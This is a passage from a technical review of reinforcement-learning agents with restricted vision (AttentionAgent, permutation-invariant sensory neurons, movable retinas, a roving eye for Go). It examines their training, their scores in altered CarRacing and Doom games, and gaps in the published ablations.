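The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) needs only a score for each version of the agent it tries. It treats the 3,667 parameters as a single point in a space with 3,667 dimensions and searches that space with a cloud of candidate points. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the steps of one generation:

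1. Draw candidates $x_1,\dots,x_\lambda$ from a normal distribution, $x_k\sim m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C)$. The mean $m$ is the centre of the cloud, the step size $\sigma$ sets how wide it is, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape.
2. Let every candidate play, and rank the candidates by score.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, typically the better half, with the largest weights on the highest-ranked.
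4. Stretch the cloud along directions in which successful candidates lay, by updating $C$.
5. Adjust $\sigma$. If recent moves of the centre point in similar directions, longer steps would cover the ground faster, so $\sigma$ grows. If they cancel each other out, it shrinks.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every reward in the game would not change the search. It also works with an agent that sorts and discards patches, because it does not use the agent's internal computations.

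$C$ records how every parameter varies with every other, so it grows quickly with the number of parameters. For AttentionAgent it has about 6.7 million distinct entries, which a computer can handle, but for a network the size of the PPO agent it would have about 99 billion. The tight bottleneck made this kind of training practical, and the training allowed a bottleneck that sorts and discards patches.

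Tang and colleagues used 256 candidates per generation and an initial standard deviation of 0.1. Luck affects the score of any one episode, so they averaged each candidate's score over 16 episodes in CarRacing and 5 in DoomTakeCover. One generation therefore took 4,096 races or 1,280 Doom episodes. Pinto reports that the original training lasted 2,000 generations, which comes to about 8 million races.

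Even with averaging, the ranking in DoomTakeCover is noisy. The fully trained agent's scores have a standard deviation of 589 points across episodes. If candidates vary about as much, an average over five episodes has a standard error of about 263 points, so a mediocre candidate can easily outrank a good one. Hansen warns that the method's step-size rule works less well when scores are very noisy.

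The search can also settle too early on one way of selecting patches. In experiments with a related agent, Pinto found that the controller adapts to whatever the selector currently passes on. A new selector that might be better in the long run scores badly at first because it gives the existing controller unfamiliar positions. The patches a trained agent selects may therefore reflect what the search happened to find early, and others might have worked better.

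### Scores in the unmodified games

Tang and colleagues compared their agent with four others. Ha and Schmidhuber's world model first learns to compress frames into a short code and to predict the next code, and a tiny controller then uses the result to choose actions. Risi and Stanley's genetic algorithm evolves all parts of a network of the same design together. Their later method, Deep Innovation Protection, adds a second objective that keeps the population of candidates diverse. The fourth is the PPO agent. The figures are averages and standard deviations over 100 episodes.

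| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Score required | 900 | 750 |
| World model | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | not reported |
| Genetic algorithm | 903 ± 73 | not reported |
| Deep Innovation Protection | not reported | 824 ± 492 |
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |

AttentionAgent has the highest average in both games, but its lead over the world model is small. In DoomTakeCover the lead is 33 points and the standard error of the difference is about 81, so the two are indistinguishable. In CarRacing the lead is 8 points, about three standard errors, which is enough to show that this trained agent scores higher than the other but not that its design is better. When Tang and colleagues ran the released versions of the other agents, the world model scored 901 in CarRacing and 959 in DoomTakeCover, and the genetic algorithm scored 859 in CarRacing, below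 the required 900.

The PPO agent is a weak representative of gradient-trained agents. Tang and colleagues found few published solutions to CarRacing, so they searched forums and code repositories. They found two PPO programs, which both scored between 800 and 900 under the proper rules, and used the better one. PPO also did poorly in DoomTakeCover, as DQN had in other researchers' tests. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only survival may give such methods too little to learn from.

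Pinto trained the patch agent again with half as many generations, half as many candidates and eight episodes per candidate. In CarRacing, that is an eighth of the original number of races. The agent scored 889 in CarRacing, just short of solving the game, and 959 in DoomTakeCover. The original CarRacing score therefore seems to depend on a very long search. Pinto's 95% margin for the CarRacing score, 5.84 points over 400 races, implies a standard deviation of about 60 points between races, four times that of the original agent.

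### What the agent selects

In CarRacing, most of the selected patches lie along the edges of the road, and the selection shifts to a bend before the car starts to turn. More lie on the left, which makes sense because the track runs counter-clockwise. Tang and colleagues also recorded the importance of patches over 20 episodes. The highest-ranked patches showed the red-and-white markers at bends, those near the boundary of the top 5% showed the edge of the road, and those with almost no votes showed featureless areas. The distribution of votes was similar from one episode to the next.

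In DoomTakeCover, the agent selects fireballs and monsters, and also the wall when it gets close to a corner. More surprisingly, it often selects the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the player's portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the panel as a fixed reference point for judging the distance to the fireballs. However, the panel's coordinates are the same in every frame, so the controller could have learned them as a constant instead. The panel may also just fill spare places, since the selector has to return ten patches even when only two fireballs are in view, and a patch that is always in the same spot does little harm.

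The highlighted patches show only what the controller received, which may be more than it used, so they may not explain what the agent does. Pinto's own agent played two of the same games with much less information. It divides the frame into regions of similar colour, about 11 to 13 per frame instead of 529 patches, and passes on the centre of one. In CarRacing that region was usually the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie on the side towards which the road bends. The agent scored 910 using only the two coordinates of that centre in each frame, so the game requires very little visual information. In DoomTakeCover the agent ignored the fireballs. It followed the rightmost monster and moved from side to side in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at where the player is when they throw. It scored 931, statistically indistinguishable from the retrained patch agent's 959.

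Pinto suggests that the patch agent's LSTM may also rely mainly on rhythmic movement and make little use of the fireballs' coordinates. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, since two agents can survive equally long by different means. When Pinto gave his agent ten regions and a larger network, it appeared to react more to fireballs, and its score rose to 1,193. Scrambling the fireballs' coordinates before they reach the patch agent's controller would test the idea directly. If the agent survived just as long, selecting fireballs would have little effect on how it plays.

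## How AttentionAgent performs in altered games

Tang and colleagues tested the trained AttentionAgent in six altered games, three versions of CarRacing and three of DoomTakeCover, without training it further. They conclude that it "generalizes well to all modifications while the baselines fail". Their scores support the claim about AttentionAgent, but two of the three CarRacing baselines scored almost as well in one of the altered versions as in the original game.

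### The six changes

CarRacing changes in three ways:

- The road and the grass change colour. At the start of each episode the program draws two numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, adds one to the road's red, green and blue values and adds the other to those of the grass. Since all three values move together, each surface mostly becomes lighter or darker.
- Black bars cover the left and right edges of the window. Each is 75 pixels wide in a window 1,000 pixels wide, so together they hide 15% of the picture.
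- A red blob appears to the north-east of the car and keeps that position relative to it.

In the altered versions of DoomTakeCover, the walls are higher, the floor has a different texture, or a blue blob containing text hovers in the upper part of the screen.

Nearly all of these changes are distractions. The colour change goes slightly further because it affects the road, which the driver needs to see. None of the six tests alters the fireballs, the monsters or the shape of the track.

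### The scores

The tables give averages and standard deviations over 100 episodes, with the share of the original score that each agent retained.

| CarRacing | Original | Colour change | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 (73%) | 166 ± 137 (18%) | 446 ± 299 (50%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 (51%) | 675 ± 254 (79%) | 833 ± 135 (97%) |
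| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 (58%) | 615 ± 217 (71%) | 855 ± 172 (99%) |
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 (95%) | 900 ± 35 (98%) | 898 ± 53 (98%) |

| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | Floor texture | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 (25%) | 218 ± 69 (23%) | 240 ± 63 (25%) |
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 (83%) | 1120 ± 613 (100%) | 1035 ± 627 (92%) |

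AttentionAgent has the highest score in every column. It still drives well in all three versions of CarRacing. Its average of 900 with side bars is right at the threshold for solving the game, and its averages of 866 and 898 in the other two versions are below it.

The red blob does not separate the agents in the way the paper claims. With the blob on screen, PPO retained 99% of its score and the genetic algorithm 97%. AttentionAgent led PPO by 49 points in the original game and by 43 with the blob, so the blob did not widen the gap. An ordinary convolutional network, which reads the whole frame, had learned to drive without being disturbed by a large red object. Tang and colleagues note that PPO and the genetic algorithm did better in these tests than the world model, and suggest that training the whole network on the task lets it give more weight to the regions that matter.

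The world model also has a tight bottleneck, the short code that its controller receives, but it lost half its score to the blob and four fifths to the bars. The small input gave no protection because irrelevant content could still get into it. The part that produces the code learned to reconstruct whole images, and a good reconstruction has to include a black bar or a red blob. When one appears, the code changes and misleads the controller.

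Under the colour change, PPO scored 505 ± 464, a standard deviation almost as large as the average. An agent that scored 900 in 58% of episodes and −50 in the rest would have nearly the same result, 501 ± 469, so PPO probably drove normally with some colours and not at all with others. The paper gives only the average, not scores by size of colour shift, so it doesn't show where PPO starts to fail. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points to a possible cause. It compares image features for green and red grass on about 800 matching CarRacing frames, taken from agents trained with PPO. Ordinary features had little in common across the two colours, even when the frames showed the same moment of driving.

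### Doubts about the Doom scores

In the altered versions of DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent is compared with only one baseline, the world model, which performed worst of the baselines on two of the three changes to CarRacing. Deep Innovation Protection had also solved the original Doom game, but the altered tests do not include it. The Doom results therefore show only that AttentionAgent transfers better than the world model.

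AttentionAgent's losses in these altered games are hard to interpret because scores vary so much between episodes. The standard error of a difference between two of its averages is 80 to 90 points, so the 90-point loss with hovering text could easily be due to chance. The 191-point loss with higher walls probably isn't, and it makes sense because the agent selects patches of wall when it nears a corner.

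The agent may also survive mainly by moving rhythmically, as Pinto and Tavares suggest. If so, a new floor texture would hardly affect its score, and the 100% result would be little evidence of how well its selector copes with change. Counting how many of the ten patches still land on fireballs and monsters in the altered rooms would help to settle this.

### An independent measurement of the original score

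The share of its score that an agent retains in an altered game depends on the original score as much as on the altered one. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports an independent test of AttentionAgent and the world model in unaltered CarRacing over two million random tracks. AttentionAgent averaged 903 with a standard deviation of 49, and the world model averaged 899 with a standard deviation of 46. AttentionAgent's original score of 914 ± 15 over 100 episodes looks like a lucky sample. Relative to the 903 average, the side bars and the blob did not measurably lower AttentionAgent's score, and the colour change lowered it by about 4%.

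The same test also measured rare failures, which 100 episodes are too few to reveal. AttentionAgent scored below 150 about once in 40,000 races (roughly 50 in two million), and the world model about once in 105,000 (roughly 19 in two million). These rates are imprecise because the counts are small, but the world model appears to be safer. The failures tended to occur on tracks whose successive checkpoints differed sharply in angle and in distance from the centre. AttentionAgent failed in two distinct ways and the world model in one. Restricting AttentionAgent to ten patches did not make it more reliable on unusual tracks, even with the game's normal colours and scenery.

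### False lanes, videos and noise

Tang and colleagues also describe three changes that made their agent fail. In one, they drew a second lane beside the real one, with a different amount of blue. The agent selected patches on the false lane, crossed into it and drove there. Its controller receives only coordinates, so it cannot distinguish one lane's edge from another's. According to the paper, much of the agent's ability to generalise comes from attending to the right thing rather than from reasoning about the scene.

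In another test, a YouTube video of cats replaced the grass. The selected patches landed on a cat with a white belly, and the car stopped. In the last test, random noise replaced the background. All ten patches then fell on the noise, and the score dropped to −58 ± 12. A car that never moves loses 100 points over 1,000 steps, so if the episodes ran to full length, the car covered about 4% of the track.

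The videos and the noise are only distractors, which a visual bottleneck should handle best. But a new background replaces most of the image patches that determine what the agent attends to, while a blob replaces only a few. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the AttentionAgent paper for this weakness, warning that attention-based methods may generalise poorly in new settings or under heavy distraction.

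None of these three tests included another agent, so they show limits of AttentionAgent but not whether its narrow view made it perform worse. PPO might also have driven onto the false lane, and might have scored no better than −58 in noise. The designers concede in their conclusion that their six main modifications "are catered to attention-based methods".

### The effect of the number of patches

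Tang and colleagues next trained new agents in the noisy version from the start and varied how many patches they kept.

| Patches kept | Score in noise | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 | 3,027 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 | 3,667 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 | 4,947 |

(The parameter totals follow from the design, since each extra patch gives the controller two more inputs.)

Selecting more patches helped, and the paper mentions further improvement with 30. With five patches or fewer, the agent still selected noise rather than the road. It learned to steer away from the noisy patches, which mark the off-road area. Twenty patches outline that area better than five, so this strategy works better with more patches.

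This is the only experiment in the paper that varies the number of patches the agent uses, and it tests how well agents learn in noise rather than how well agents trained without noise transfer to it. The agents with more patches also had larger controllers, which may explain part of the gain. Nobody has reported how agents with five or 20 patches perform under the colour change, the bars or the blob, where the case for a narrow view would be stronger.

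The noise experiment also suggests that game reward alone may be too weak a signal to train a good selector. The game studies don't compare training with and without an extra signal, but *TaskSense* (2026) does so in simulated control tasks. Its agent learns where to attend partly by inferring, from successive observations, which action it took. When trained with moving natural images behind the task, the agent concentrated its attention on the legs of a simulated cheetah. Without the extra signal, its attention was more diffuse. AttentionAgent, by contrast, had not trained on the altered games in its six tests.

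### What else differed between the agents

AttentionAgent does much better than PPO under the colour change and the side bars, and luck in the choice of episodes cannot explain the difference. However, the agents differ in several ways, any of which might be the cause.

Training method may explain why AttentionAgent and PPO perform differently in the altered games, since AttentionAgent was trained by evolution and PPO by gradients. The genetic algorithm gives a partial check because it also evolves its agent but lets it use the whole frame. Its retained shares of 51%, 79% and 97% are much closer to PPO's 58%, 71% and 99% than to AttentionAgent's. Evolution alone is therefore not enough to produce AttentionAgent's results, though AttentionAgent was trained with a different evolutionary method, and the comparison rests on one trained agent of each design.

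Size is harder to rule out as an explanation, because AttentionAgent is by far the smallest agent, and a very small network has less room to memorise the exact green of the grass. An evolved agent of similar size that received the whole frame, perhaps at very low resolution, would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

AttentionAgent discards most of the patches and also withholds the contents of the remaining ones from the controller. The colour change alters the patches on the road's edge as well as those in the grass, so discarding the grass cannot explain why the agent copes. A more plausible explanation is that the controller receives no colours. The selector does receive them, but it still ranks the road's edge highly when the shades shift a little. Discarding regions could matter more for the bars and the blob, which occupy particular places. Testing a controller that received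 the colours of the same ten patches would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

A controller may also need very little information to drive in CarRacing. *Reward as Observation* (2026) describes an agent that receives only its rewards and past actions, with no image. Since each new piece of track brings points, the rewards indicate whether the car is on the road. This agent averaged 775 in CarRacing over 50 trials and 716 after a drastic change of colours, a difference that chance could easily explain. Unlike AttentionAgent, it needs to receive rewards while it plays, and it drives worse in the original game. It still scored higher after the colour change than PPO and the world model did under a milder one in the AttentionAgent tests. An agent can therefore be robust to colour changes in this game without selecting anything from the picture.

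Several ablations, meaning tests that remove or replace one part of an agent, are missing:

- ten patches chosen at random, or always from the same places, in the altered games
- the same selector with patch contents passed on
- an agent with full vision that matches AttentionAgent in size and training
- different numbers of patches in the six altered games
- several training runs of each agent

Work on other agents shows that such tests are feasible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the size of a planning agent's bottleneck and the type of attention, and bases each result on 20 training runs. Agents whose attention had to pick a few objects learned faster at first than agents with soft attention, but their predictions ended up similarly accurate. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)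 compares training methods, using ten agents for each of four algorithms. It tests them in Breakout with either recoloured bricks or changes to the score display and top wall that affect a similar number of pixels. Neither study tests AttentionAgent, so neither resolves the confounds in its results.

### Shuffled patches: the 2021 follow-up

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, addressed the failure with new backgrounds. They placed a new layer in front of AttentionAgent's selector and designed it to be permutation-invariant, which means that its output stays the same when its inputs, such as squares cut from the screen, are shuffled.

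In CarRacing, the agent turns the frames grey, stacks the last four, and cuts the stack into 256 non-overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels. Identical small modules, the "sensory neurons" of the title, each process one patch without receiving its position. Each module produces a key from the patch's changes between frames and the agent's previous action, and a value from the grey pixels themselves.

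Attention then combines the messages:

$$m=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)VW_v .$$

$K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, with one patch per row, the three $W$ tables hold learned weights, and $d_q$ is a constant that keeps the scores in range. The important difference from AttentionAgent's own selector lies in $Q$, the table of queries. In AttentionAgent the queries come from the patches, but here they are 1,024 fixed rows that do not depend on the image. Each row of the output is a weighted sum over patches,

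$$m_j=\sum_{i=1}^{256} w_{ji}\,(v_iW_v),$$

where $v_i$ is the value of patch $i$, and the weight $w_{ji}$ measures how well its key fits query $j$ compared with the other keys. If two patches swap places, their keys and values move together, so the same terms appear in a different order and the sum does not change. With two patches that have weights 0.7 and 0.3 and values 10 and 20, the result is 13 whichever comes first.

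Tang and Ha arrange the output's 1,024 rows of 16 numbers in a 32-by-32 grid, which AttentionAgent's selector processes as an image. The selector picks the ten highest-ranked cells and passes their coordinates to the controller. These coordinates now identify rows of the output rather than places on the screen.

The full agent scored 801 ± 147 in CarRacing, compared with 901 ± 54 for AttentionAgent in the same study. Some loss is expected because each module needs a few steps to identify its input. But the agent can drive with a shuffled screen, where AttentionAgent's coordinates would be meaningless. It scored 732 when the patches changed places every 25 steps and 805 when they changed every 500. A similar agent in Pong was much more sensitive to reshuffling. Its score fell from a perfect 21 without reshuffling to −2 with a reshuffle every 200 steps and −20 with one every 25.

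In Pong, the researchers also removed random patches from the screen. Agents did worse the more patches were missing. An agent trained with 80% of the patches removed rarely beat its opponent under those conditions, but it achieved a fair result when given the whole screen, without further training.

### New backgrounds

The more important test for restricted vision replaced the green grass with one of four pictures. For comparison, Tang and Ha tested NetRand, a method that exposes the agent to many colours and textures by passing training images through randomly changing filters. They tested it alone and in front of AttentionAgent's selector. The column headings are their names for the pictures.

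| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| Permutation-invariant agent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

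AttentionAgent failed with all four pictures. Its score of −107 is lower than a stationary car would get, so in at least some episodes it must have driven far enough off the track to incur the penalty.

The permutation-invariant agent retained 81%, 63%, 83% and 21% of its original score. The paper calls most of these drops mild, but that understates a fall from 801 to 503. The agent averaged 495 over the four pictures, against 359 for the combination of NetRand and AttentionAgent. Most of that lead comes from the KOF picture, where the combination failed completely. The combination was ahead by 206 points with Mt. Fuji behind the track, and the two were level with Ukiyoe.

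### Restriction or encoder?

Selecting ten items was not enough to make an agent robust to a new background. Three of the four agents in the table select exactly ten items to pass on, but one fails with every background picture, one performs well with two, and one performs well with three. Since the restriction is the same, the difference must come from what happens to the image before selection.

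Restricted vision may not have been necessary for robustness either. NetRand without AttentionAgent's selector scored 480 in the original game, 533 with the Ukiyoe picture, and 74% of its original score with Mt. Fuji. Adding the selector raised its score in the original game to 885, of which it retained 80% with Mt. Fuji and 74% with Ukiyoe. The selector, or the evolutionary training that came with it, made the agent a far better driver but did not clearly raise the share of its score that it retained. The comparison is loose because NetRand alone learned the game so poorly, but it supports the view that varied training images can provide some of the robustness designers hope to get from restricted vision.

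Permutation invariance does not fully explain the new agent's results. It guarantees that moving patches around will not change the output, but changing a patch's contents changes its value and, as the car moves, its key. Tang and Ha suspect that the layer learned to remove irrelevant information because it had to interpret sequences of observations and actions. Other features of the design could have the same effect. Unlike AttentionAgent, the new agent discards colour. It also rescales the numbers in each patch to a common average and spread, which removes much of the difference between a bright background and a dark one. Its keys depend on change over time, so a surface that looks the same from frame to frame has little influence on them.

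Early versions of the car jittered from left to right even on straight road, probably because the agent relied on change, and constant steering kept the picture moving and made the keys more informative. Blending each output with the previous one stopped the jitter, which is another difference from AttentionAgent.

Restriction may still be useful. The new layer uses soft attention, so every patch has some influence, but the influence is concentrated. Tang and Ha identified the patch with the largest weight for each of the 1,024 queries and found only 10 to 20 different patches at each step. In the examples they show, these patches lie along the edges of the road, with both the original background and an unfamiliar one. The layer may therefore have learned to restrict itself, and to do so more reliably than AttentionAgent's selector. Blanking every patch outside that small group would show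 whether the others matter.

Two experiments would separate the possible causes. One would keep the new layer but drop the ten-item selection. The other would keep the selection and give AttentionAgent the same grey, rescaled patches without the new layer. The paper reports neither for CarRacing. In Pong, the agent plays perfectly with the invariant layer followed by an ordinary convolutional network, so the layer can work without hard selection. However, those tests did not change the background.

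### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated the altered-game tests and published the results. Pinto and Tavares retrained the original patch agent in 2025 but ran it only in the unmodified games. It would be interesting to run the colour test on their own agent, since a change of shade could alter how it divides the frame into regions.

In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) retrained the permutation-invariant agent and compared it with a version that transforms the keys nonlinearly before attention. After 800 generations in CarRacing, the original design scored 383 ± 184 and the modified one 827 ± 34. The modified agent converged after about 700 generations and 25 days of training, compared with 4,000 generations and 73 days for the original. Muzaffar and colleagues name generalisation to unfamiliar conditions as one aim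 of their CarRacing experiment but give scores only for the standard background.

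## Movable retinas and glimpses

Unlike AttentionAgent, an agent with a movable retina or a glimpse chooses where to look before it reads any pixels. This gives it a guarantee that AttentionAgent lacks. If a new decoration appears only where the agent never looks in the original game, and doesn't affect how the game runs, the agent's views, moves and final score all stay the same.

The guarantee fails if the window lands on the decoration for even one step. The unfamiliar view may cause the agent to look somewhere unhelpful next, and it cannot see the rest of the screen to find its way back. Robustness therefore depends on where the agent has learned to look. Most research on these agents is about how to train them to choose where to look, and few studies changed the game after training.

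### Telling triangles from squares with nine cells

Dario Floreano's laboratory in Lausanne published an early demonstration in 2004. The task was to recognise shapes rather than to play a game. Each 320 by 240 pixel image showed one black triangle or square, between 20 and 100 pixels high, at a random place on a white background. The triangle's base was twice its height, so it had the same area as a square of equal height, and a network could not tell the shapes apart by the amount of black.

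The artificial retina was a grid of 3 by 3 cells. Each cell covered a square with sides of 5, 10 or 20 pixels and passed on either its average grey level or the value of a single pixel. At its widest, the retina covered about 5% of the image. The nine values, plus a signal that the retina had reached the border, fed directly into six output units. Two of these classified the shape as a triangle or a square. The other four set the direction and distance of the retina's next movement, its zoom, and whether cells averaged their pixels. The output units also received their own previous values, which gave the network a small memory. The network had 96 connection weights and 6 thresholds.

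A genetic algorithm set these numbers. In each generation, 100 networks looked at 20 images each and answered at each of 50 steps per image. A network's fitness was its share of correct answers, so one that always answered "square" scored 0.5. The algorithm copied the 20 best networks, mutated and recombined the copies, and repeated this for 150 generations. By the last step of each image, the best networks identified every shape correctly. They moved the retina to the shape, slid it along one side, and answered "square" if the edge was vertical.

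For comparison, the researchers trained a network that could not move its view and covered the whole image with 192 fixed cells of 20 by 20 pixels. They tried several learning rates and up to 15 hidden units (units between input and output), but the network never did better than chance.

The comparison was partly fair, because the fixed cells were as large as the retina's cells at its widest setting, the same program drew the images, and the fixed network trained on as many batches of 20 images as evolution had used. But the retina had 50 looks at each image and could place its cells almost anywhere, while the fixed network had one look through a rigid grid. A square of 20 pixels fits inside one fixed cell or spreads over two or four, so averaging removes most of its outline.

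The fixed network also had to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image. A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same filters everywhere. The researchers acknowledged that a different architecture might learn the task. Their result shows that movement lets a very simple network learn the task, but it doesn't show that seeing the whole image is a disadvantage. They didn't test a retina that moved at random or along a fixed route, which would have shown whether it mattered where the retina looked.

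None of this tested a changed environment. The shapes varied in place and size, but they came from the same source in training and testing. To include shapes only 5 pixels high, the researchers evolved new networks.

### Driving with a movable retina

The same laboratory evolved drivers for a car simulator set in the Swiss Alps. The view through the windscreen measured 600 by 400 pixels. The retina now had 5 by 5 cells and covered between 1% and 26% of that view, depending on its zoom. Each driver had two attempts of up to a minute on each of three circuits and earned fitness for the distance it covered before leaving the road.

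The best drivers matched or beat well-trained people on the same circuits. Some zoomed in on the far edge of the road and kept it at the same place in the retina. As the car drifted towards that edge, the retina had to point lower to keep it there. The network steered by how low the retina was pointing rather than by the contents of the picture, much as AttentionAgent's controller uses only the coordinates of its patches. The drivers started from random places on the road, but the researchers reported no results on circuits outside the training set.

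They also evolved a controller for a real wheeled robot in an office where visitors could walk around during training. The camera could point almost anywhere in the room, but the evolved robots aimed it down at the edge between the dark floor and the white walls of their enclosure. That view would exclude most of what visitors were doing. The screens in the game studies contained no such planned distractions. However, the robots had encountered visitors during training, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar distractions.

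Suzuki, van der Blij and Floreano (2006) used new roads in a later study from the laboratory, *Omnidirectional Active Vision for Evolutionary Car Driving*. They simulated a model car with a camera that sees in all directions at once. A retina of 5 by 5 cells moved over the image without zooming. For comparison, they also evolved cars with an ordinary camera that could turn and tilt. The three circuits were shaped like an ellipse, a banana and a figure-eight, and the fitness measure rewarded driving fast with little steering.

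The cars with the ordinary camera reached higher fitness on all three circuits, partly because the cars with the all-round camera spent time at the start searching for the road. But the ordinary-camera cars steered by following the edge of the road, which is misleading at the crossing in the figure-eight, and they drove off the road there several times. The best car with the all-round camera moved its retina at the crossing to look farther ahead, found the straight road beyond and corrected its course.

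In preliminary tests, the best cars evolved on the figure-eight track could also drive on the ellipse and the banana. This is zero-shot transfer to new layouts, but an easy case, because the figure-eight contains every kind of bend found in the other two. Suzuki and colleagues report no scores for these tests and did not evolve a car that used the whole image, so the retina's contribution is unknown. They left tests with different backgrounds, road markings and textures to future work.

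### A roving eye for Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The standard board has 19 by 19 intersections, but people often learn on smaller ones. Go suits tests of transfer because the rules stay the same as the board grows. The change of size is a serious obstacle for an ordinary neural network. If it has one set of inputs for each intersection of a 5 by 5 board, it has none for the extra intersections of a 7 by 7 board. Learning directly on larger boards had also proved difficult. Perez-Bergquist (2001) evolved Go networks with and without parts that specialised in regions of the board, and found that neither kind scaled beyond 7 by 7.

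*Evolving a Roving Eye for Go* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) uses a network that sees a small area of the board and moves over it. Its input is the same size on every board, so the same network can play on boards of different sizes. The fullest account is in Stanley's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* (2004).

The eye stands on one intersection, faces north, south, east or west, and sees the surrounding 3 by 3 area. That is 36% of a 5 by 5 board and 18% of a 7 by 7 board. For each of the nine intersections, two inputs indicate a black stone, a white stone, an empty point or the border. Eight more inputs count the black and white stones outside this area, to the front, back, left and right, without giving their exact positions. Two give the eye's position, one indicates whether a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids playing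 there, and one is constant. The total is 30 inputs on a board of any size.

At each time step, the eye can move forward, turn, pause, place a stone where it stands, or pass. It moves or turns if the output for that action exceeds 0.5, and it can do both at once. If no movement or turning output exceeds 0.5, the eye takes the action with the strongest other output above 0.5. If it has not placed a stone or passed within 100 steps, the program forces it to pass. Turning is useful because many Go positions are rotated versions of one another. The eye can view a position from another side and use the same weights instead of learning each version separately.

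The eye needs memory because it never sees distant stones together. Stanley and Miikkulainen used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks, adjusts their weights, and adds units and connections. The added connections can be recurrent, which provides this memory.

**The opponent and the score.** The eye always played black, which moves first, against Gnugo, a free Go program that always responds to the same moves in the same way. Gnugo also estimates the score after every move. If $e_i$ is white's estimated lead after move $i$, $n$ is the number of moves before the last, and $e_f$ is white's final lead, the fitness was

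$$f=100-\left(\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i+e_f\right).$$

For example, if white led by 5 points on average and by 10 at the end, the fitness would be $100-(10+10)=80$. Because fitness counted the whole game, evolution could still favor better play even while the eye was losing every stone.

Stanley describes ten evolutionary runs on the 5 by 5 board. At first the eyes lost stones soon after placing them. By generation 400 they could control the centre and hold more territory than Gnugo. The champion of a typical run, with a fitness of 99, became the starting point for the larger board.

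### From the small board to the larger one

In the first, zero-shot test, the 5 by 5 champion could operate on a 7 by 7 board, but its strategy failed against Gnugo. It began to build the line of stones that had worked on the small board, but the line did not connect and could not span the larger one. Gnugo surrounded the stones while the eye did nothing but pass. On the small board the game had ended once the line was complete, so the eye had never needed to respond to an attack.

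The second test allowed further training. Fifteen runs on the 7 by 7 board began with slightly mutated copies of the champion, and 15 began from scratch. The average fitness of the runs with a pretrained eye was significantly higher ($p<0.05$) in generations 2 to 237, 383 to 451 and 495 to 500. Within 25 generations, these runs reached a level that the runs from scratch took about ten times as long to reach.

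Stanley and Miikkulainen claim in their abstract that experience on a small board is an advantage for further learning on a larger one. This is a weaker result than zero-shot transfer, because an agent can start with useful weights and still play badly until it has retrained.

The lasting advantage is also less certain than the early one. Stanley suggests that eyes trained from scratch may never catch up, but the difference was not significant in generations 238 to 382 and 452 to 494. The comparison leaves out the champion's earlier training on the small board. Games there are shorter and simpler, so the head start may still be worth the extra computing time, but a fair test would give the runs from scratch the same total computing time. All 15 pretrained runs descended from one champion, and other champions might have helped more or less.

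Changing the opponent would have tested another kind of transfer. One champion on the 7 by 7 board had learned to exploit Gnugo's tendency to place unnecessary stones, which lost Gnugo points under the scoring rules. Stanley expected the eyes to fail against a stronger or very different player and suggested evolving them against each other instead. A master's thesis, *Evolving a roving-eye for go revisited* (2007), pursued that suggestion by running NEAT's evaluations in parallel on a cluster of computers.

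### Doubts about scaling

A 7 by 7 board has only 24 more intersections than a 5 by 5 board, while a full board has 361. In *A Scalable Machine Learning Approach to Go*, Wu and Baldi used evolution and reinforcement learning to train randomly initialized networks on 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 boards, and found that these methods did not scale well. The networks trained on small boards played poorly on larger ones. Wu and Baldi did not test the roving eye, but its champion had failed in much the same way on the 7 by 7 board.

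Wu and Baldi had more success with a different source of training. Their network applies the same small set of weights at every intersection and passes information across the whole board, so it also works at any size. They trained it on human amateur games on 9 by 9 boards, then tested it on professional 19 by 19 games without retraining. On average, it gave the professionals' moves a probability of about 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 281 for random choice. Predicting moves is easier than winning games, so this doesn't show that the network is a strong player, but it does show that a network that sees the whole board can transfer zero-shot to a much larger one.

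Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *A Scalable Neural Network Architecture for Board Games*, also report that an evolved network for boards of any size scales well to larger ones. A design can therefore transfer across board sizes without a small window. The roving eye and Wu and Baldi's network also each use the same weights wherever they are applied on the board. Nobody has compared the two designs with the same training, so it is unclear whether the small window contributes anything beyond this weight sharing.

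### Training a glimpse by trial and error

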